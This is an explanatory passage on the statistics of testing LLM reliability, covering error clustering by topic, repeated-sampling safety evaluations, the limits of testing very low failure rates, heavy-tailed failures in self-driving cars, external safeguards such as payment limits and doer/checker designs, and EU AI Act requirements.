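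Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases does not show that a drug is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same applies to LLMs. If the clinic's marker notices only 60% of errors, 300 apparently perfect answers support an upper limit of about 1.7% on the error rate, not 1%.

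The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, but the limit is higher because each subgroup has fewer patients. If none of 3,000 patients has a certain side effect, its rate is probably below 0.1% for patients like those in the trial. If only 60 of them were over 85, the limit for that age group is about 5%.

In an LLM test, the subgroups are topics. Suppose the clinic's 300 questions cover ten topics equally. If errors are evenly spread, every question tests the same error rate, and the 1% limit holds for each topic. If they aren't, only a topic's own 30 questions count toward its limit, which rises to about 9.5%. (The rule of three gives 10%, slightly too high for small samples.) To support a 1% limit for each topic separately, the clinic would need 300 error-free answers per topic, or 3,000 in all.

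A system that makes no errors in nine topics and is wrong 9.5% of the time in the tenth has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-question test. System B, which is wrong 45.5% of the time in its bad topic and 0.5% of the time elsewhere, has about a 1 in 310 million chance of passing. A clean result therefore rules out extreme clustering but not moderate clustering.

The clinic can't solve this problem by assuming that errors are evenly spread. Its 300 right answers provide almost no evidence about whether the topics differ, because the score was 30 out of 30 on every topic. Testing 300 questions per topic could show that no topic's error rate exceeds 1%, but the assumption would then save no work. Evidence from elsewhere also gives the assumption little support, since GPT-6-sol made about 1.7 times as many errors on metallurgy as on electric power.

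If all 3,000 answers are right, the clinic can claim that every topic has an error rate below 1%, because any topic with a rate of 1% or more would have had to pass its own test of 300 answers. Approving only the topics that pass is riskier. If all ten topics had error rates of 1%, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed by luck.

The questions also need to be different. Asking System C 30 questions ten times each produces 300 answers, but C gets the same questions wrong every time, so the last nine rounds add no information. Despite its 5% error rate, C has a 21% chance of passing that test. With 300 different questions, its chance would be about one in five million.

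### The mix of questions in use

The first step of the clinic's argument is about its operational profile, the mix of inputs a system meets in real use, with their frequencies. If topic k makes up a share w_k of the questions and has an error rate of r_k, then

error rate in use = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_K r_K

The same model can therefore be much more reliable for one customer than for another. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines an LLM's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile, meaning the mix of tasks it is used for. At an error rate of 1%, for example, the chance of completing 100 tasks without an error is 37%. A customer can't estimate this probability from a benchmark score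 unless the benchmark's questions resemble their own.

The table shows what happens to the three invented systems when the mix changes. It starts with ten equally common topics.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Half of all questions on the tenth topic | 5% | 23% | 5% |
| An adversary picks the questions | 5% per attempt | 45.5% | 100% |

An even spread of errors across topics protects A and C when users move from one topic to another. It doesn't protect C from an adversary, who needs to find only one question that fails and can then send it repeatedly. A has no such question, but an adversary who makes 20 attempts still has a 64% chance of getting at least one error. A random sample of ordinary questions doesn't show how often the system will fail when someone is trying to make it fail.

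Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a statistical model that avoids both assuming the same error rate for all topics and testing each one from scratch. Results in one programming language affect the estimate for another, but not the estimate for law. The model also starts from a range of prior assumptions instead of a single one, and the results show how much the conclusion depends on them. It assumes that tasks are independent and that each begins in a fresh session, so it doesn't suit agents that carry information from one step to the next.

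### Three runs or a hundred

Safety tests often ask a model each question only once or a few times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) examined what this misses. The study tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B) on about 225 prompts based on AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark covering many categories of risk. Failures included harmful answers and answers to requests the model should have refused.

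In the shallow test, each model answered every prompt three times at temperature zero, which switches off sampling. All three answers were acceptable for 81.7% of model-prompt pairs. In the deeper test, the models answered each prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Prompts that had looked safe often produced failures in some of these runs. Models with similar scores in the shallow test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two.

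Three runs are too few to say much about any one prompt:

| True failure rate on a prompt | Chance of no failure in 3 runs | Chance of no failure in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 37% |
| 5% | 86% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 51% | Almost zero |

Even a prompt that fails 63% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through three runs.

Broadwater also concludes that shallow tests underestimate how often models fail. Such tests do tend to undercount the prompts on which a model is unreliable, but they need not underestimate its overall failure rate. If a model fails on 1% of runs, the average share of failures will be 1% whether a tester does three runs or 100. More runs do increase the number of prompts on which the tester sees at least one failure.

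Failures in the shallow test were concentrated on a few prompts, so new prompts improve an estimate of the overall rate more than repeats do. A tester with 22,500 runs could try 225 prompts 100 times each or 22,500 prompts once each. The first plan shows which of the 225 are unstable, and the second covers far more of what users might ask. The study has a single, independent author and the models it tested are no longer among the strongest, so the twofold difference may not hold for newer ones. The arithmetic in the table holds for any model whose runs are independent.

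### Failure rates too low to test

A practical amount of testing can support a claimed failure rate of 1% or 0.1%. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why testing can't support the much lower rates that some uses require. Their best-known example is the requirement that a critical system on a civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

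They ask what an observer with no prior knowledge of a program should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Their answer is

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t + t₀)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance that the program will run for another 1,000 without one. For a 50% chance of another billion hours without a failure, someone would first have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Someone who starts with strong confidence in the program needs less testing, but then most of their final confidence comes from that starting belief.

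Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. The faults that show up most often are found and fixed first, and the rest take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

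A good record with similar products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer who started with no opinion of it should give the next attempt an 11/12 (92%) chance of success, far below the near-certainty an aircraft needs. Mathematical proof can help, but it applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

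In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate the testing time for a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The first failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A good estimate of the failure probability would require more than one failure.

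Testing can go much faster if a system receives inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.32 years. Butler and Finelli point out that someone also has to decide whether each answer is right. This limits how quickly LLMs can be tested, even though a company can run thousands of copies and a doctor may ask only a few questions a day. Supporting a claim that the error rate is below one in a million takes three million right answers. If a specialist needs two minutes to mark each one, marking them all takes 100,000 hours. Only tasks that a program can mark, such as arithmetic, avoid this work.

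Testers can save effort by concentrating on dangerous cases. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* notes that random tests of normal driving may consist almost entirely of uneventful situations. A tester could instead try many cases of sudden braking at close range, then weight the results by how often such cases occur. But this works only if there is good reason to trust the system in ordinary cases. If ordinary cases make up 99% of driving but only 100 of the tests, passing all 100 would still allow a failure rate of up to about 3% in those cases.

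### Many rare failures

Self-driving cars have the same problem. A RAND study, whose abstract appears in *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025), found that demonstrating their safety would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, sometimes hundreds of billions. Developers hope to improve the cars during testing by fixing whatever goes wrong. Koopman (2018) shows in *Software Risk and Autonomy* that the value of these fixes depends on how many different things can go wrong.

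He compares two cases in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles on average. A billion miles of testing will produce about 1,000 surprises in both.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
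| Average distance between surprises after fixing those seen | Could be very long | 1.01 million miles |

In the second case, engineers could fix about 1,000 problems and make the car only 1% safer. Statisticians call such a collection of rare events a heavy tail, because together the events are too common to ignore. This case closely matches the claim that AI errors don't cluster. Three simple filters could catch three quarters of Qwen2.5-1.5B's TypeScript errors, so those errors are more like the first case.

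Nobody knows exactly which case describes real driving, and Koopman put a question mark beside the heavy tail on his slide. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he writes more firmly that companies have realised there are too many rare cases to catch them all. He thinks they might still catch enough to make the remaining risk acceptable, but that this is easily a decade away.

A fix can also introduce a new fault. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) argue in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* and a companion post that a company relying on road tests alone would have to restart its count of test miles from zero after every fix. Koopman (2025) adds in a mailing list message that software updates, which may come weekly, and changes in the surroundings may each invalidate earlier experience. LLM developers also update their products, so a clinic's tests of last month's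 model are evidence about this month's only to the extent that the two behave alike.

Rare failures may also happen at the same time. Koopman, Kane and Black give the examples of a blizzard, a clock change and Halloween costumes, any of which could cause many self-driving cars to fail on the same day because they all run the same software. Copies of an LLM share faults too, so if a tax rule changes overnight, thousands of firms could get the same wrong answer before anyone corrects it.

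*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), the summary of a paper by Koopman, concludes that autonomous vehicles need to detect when something is unfamiliar to remain safe. Such detection faces the difficulty described earlier for LLMs, which often give wrong answers without any sign of doubt. A safeguard that works whether or not the system recognises its error would be more dependable.

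### Limiting what an error can do

How often a system fails is separate from how much harm its failures cause. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that a system can fail rarely but catastrophically, or often but harmlessly. In the earlier example, rare errors in drug doses mattered more than frequent errors in restaurant bookings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats the severity of failures as a separate dimension and defines safety partly by whether the worst outcome remains acceptable.

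Schneier and Sanders also advise people to keep the consequences of AI mistakes in mind when choosing what to use AI for. That advice holds up even if their claim about clustering is false. *Design for Validation*, a paper on aircraft electronics, gives a related rule for engineers: a system's reliability should not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. An LLM's error rate on unfamiliar questions is one such quantity. Several kinds of safeguard limit damage without relying on it:

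| Safeguard | Example | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on values | A maximum payment | Many small errors below the limit |
| Limit on permissions | An agent can read customer files but not delete them | Misuse of what the agent may do |
| Reversible action | Archiving a file instead of deleting it | Harm that happens before anyone reverses it |
| Delay | Holding a payment for a day | Errors that nobody looks for in time |
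| Independent check of the result | Comparing a payment with the original order | Mistakes in the order |

These safeguards have to be outside the model, because an LLM may not follow an instruction in its prompt never to pay more than $1,000. In the instruction-following tests described earlier, GPT-5 met the requirements of 95.9% of the original requests, which is a good score but too low to rely on for enforcing a spending limit.

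Koopman describes a general design for this in which a "doer" carries out the task and a separate "checker" is entirely responsible for safety. The doer can be a machine-learning system that nobody fully understands. The checker is ordinary software that enforces a region of safe behaviour and triggers a safe response when the doer leaves it. Engineers keep the checker simple by making this region smaller than necessary, so the checker will sometimes block safe actions. Koopman's slides include an 8.5-tonne robotic vehicle with an enforced speed limit. Testing whether a program enforces a speed limit is far easier than testing whether a car will drive well everywhere.

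#### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company's AI agent normally pays 200 invoices a day, averaging $150 each, for a total of $30,000. It gets 5% of payments wrong. If each error is a typical payment sent to the wrong supplier, the company loses up to $1,500 a day. It could lose far more if the agent misplaced a decimal point or paid one invoice hundreds of times.

The company sets four rules in its payment software, which the agent can't change:

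- No payment may exceed $1,000.
- All payments in one day may not exceed $40,000.
- Payments may go only to suppliers on an approved list.
- Every payment waits 24 hours, during which another program compares it with the purchase order and cancels it if they don't match.

The most the company can lose in one day's payments is now $40,000. This is true whether the agent's error rate is 5% or 100%, and whether its errors are evenly spread, clustered in one type of invoice or identical on every run, so the company doesn't have to estimate any of these things. It needs the daily limit as well as the limit on single payments, because the agent could otherwise make 500 payments of $900.

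The two spending limits do little about ordinary errors, since a wrong payment of $150 is well within both. If the comparison with purchase orders catches 90% of these errors, the expected loss falls from $1,500 to $150 a day. If the comparison stops working and nobody notices for three days, the company could lose up to $120,000, so someone should regularly test it with a deliberately wrong payment.

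The rules also create work for people and can delay payments. If 2% of invoices are for more than $1,000, a person has to handle four a day. In a busy week, the agent may reach the daily limit while paying real bills, and suppliers will have to wait.

Medical doses are harder to protect in this way. Too little of a drug can harm a patient as well as too much, so the check needs a minimum as well as a maximum. An injection can't be undone, and the safe range depends on facts such as the patient's weight. If a pump's safety check gets the weight from the same LLM that chose the dose, a single mistake could make both the dose and the check wrong. The check should take the weight from the scales or the medical record. Koopman makes a similar distinction for cars, where a checker can keep steering and speed within safe limits, but perception, the task of detecting what is around the car, remains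 a uniquely difficult problem.

### What the law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Three of its articles concern testing and damage limits:

| Article | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Test the system before it goes on sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. |
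| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve a suitable level of accuracy and declare it, with the relevant metrics, in the instructions for use. |

These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

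The Act sets no general figure for accuracy, so a developer has to justify its own. A buyer would learn little from one number if errors cluster. The developers of systems A, B and C could all truthfully declare 95% accuracy, but a buyer with half of its questions on B's bad topic would get 77% from B. Article 15 allows for more than one metric, and a useful declaration would give the error rate and number of tests for each important group of questions, along with each group's share of the overall figure. Another article, on instructions for use, requires developers to report performance on specific groups of people where appropriate. Those results might show that a recruitment system does worse on older applicants, but not that it does worse on engineering jobs.

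Article 14 requires human oversight, which also has limits. Koopman lists four conditions for remote assistants to be able to help self-driving taxis. The car has to detect when it needs help, the assistant has to understand the situation, there has to be enough time and control to resolve it, and the assistant has to avoid mistakes. If each condition held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only 81% of the time. A power cut could also make many cars request help at once, leaving too few assistants to respond.

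Engineering standards have long addressed the limits of testing. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, is not specific to AI. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, but includes the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

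ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. ICSE's *Autonomous Vehicles and Software Safety Engineering*, the summary of a conference talk, calls safety cases the approach of choice for these vehicles and says that brute-force road testing won't ensure their safety. The standard requires the developer to state its claims, support them and keep checking the assumptions once the vehicles are on the road, but it doesn't prescribe a fixed number of test miles.

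A safety case for the invoice agent could include the claim that the agent's payments will never lose the company more than $40,000 in a day. The evidence would be a review of the few lines of code that enforce the limit, tests at $39,999 and $40,001, and proof that the agent has no other way to move money. A claim that the agent pays fewer than 1% of invoices wrongly would need hundreds of correctly marked payments for each type of invoice, and a new set after every update.
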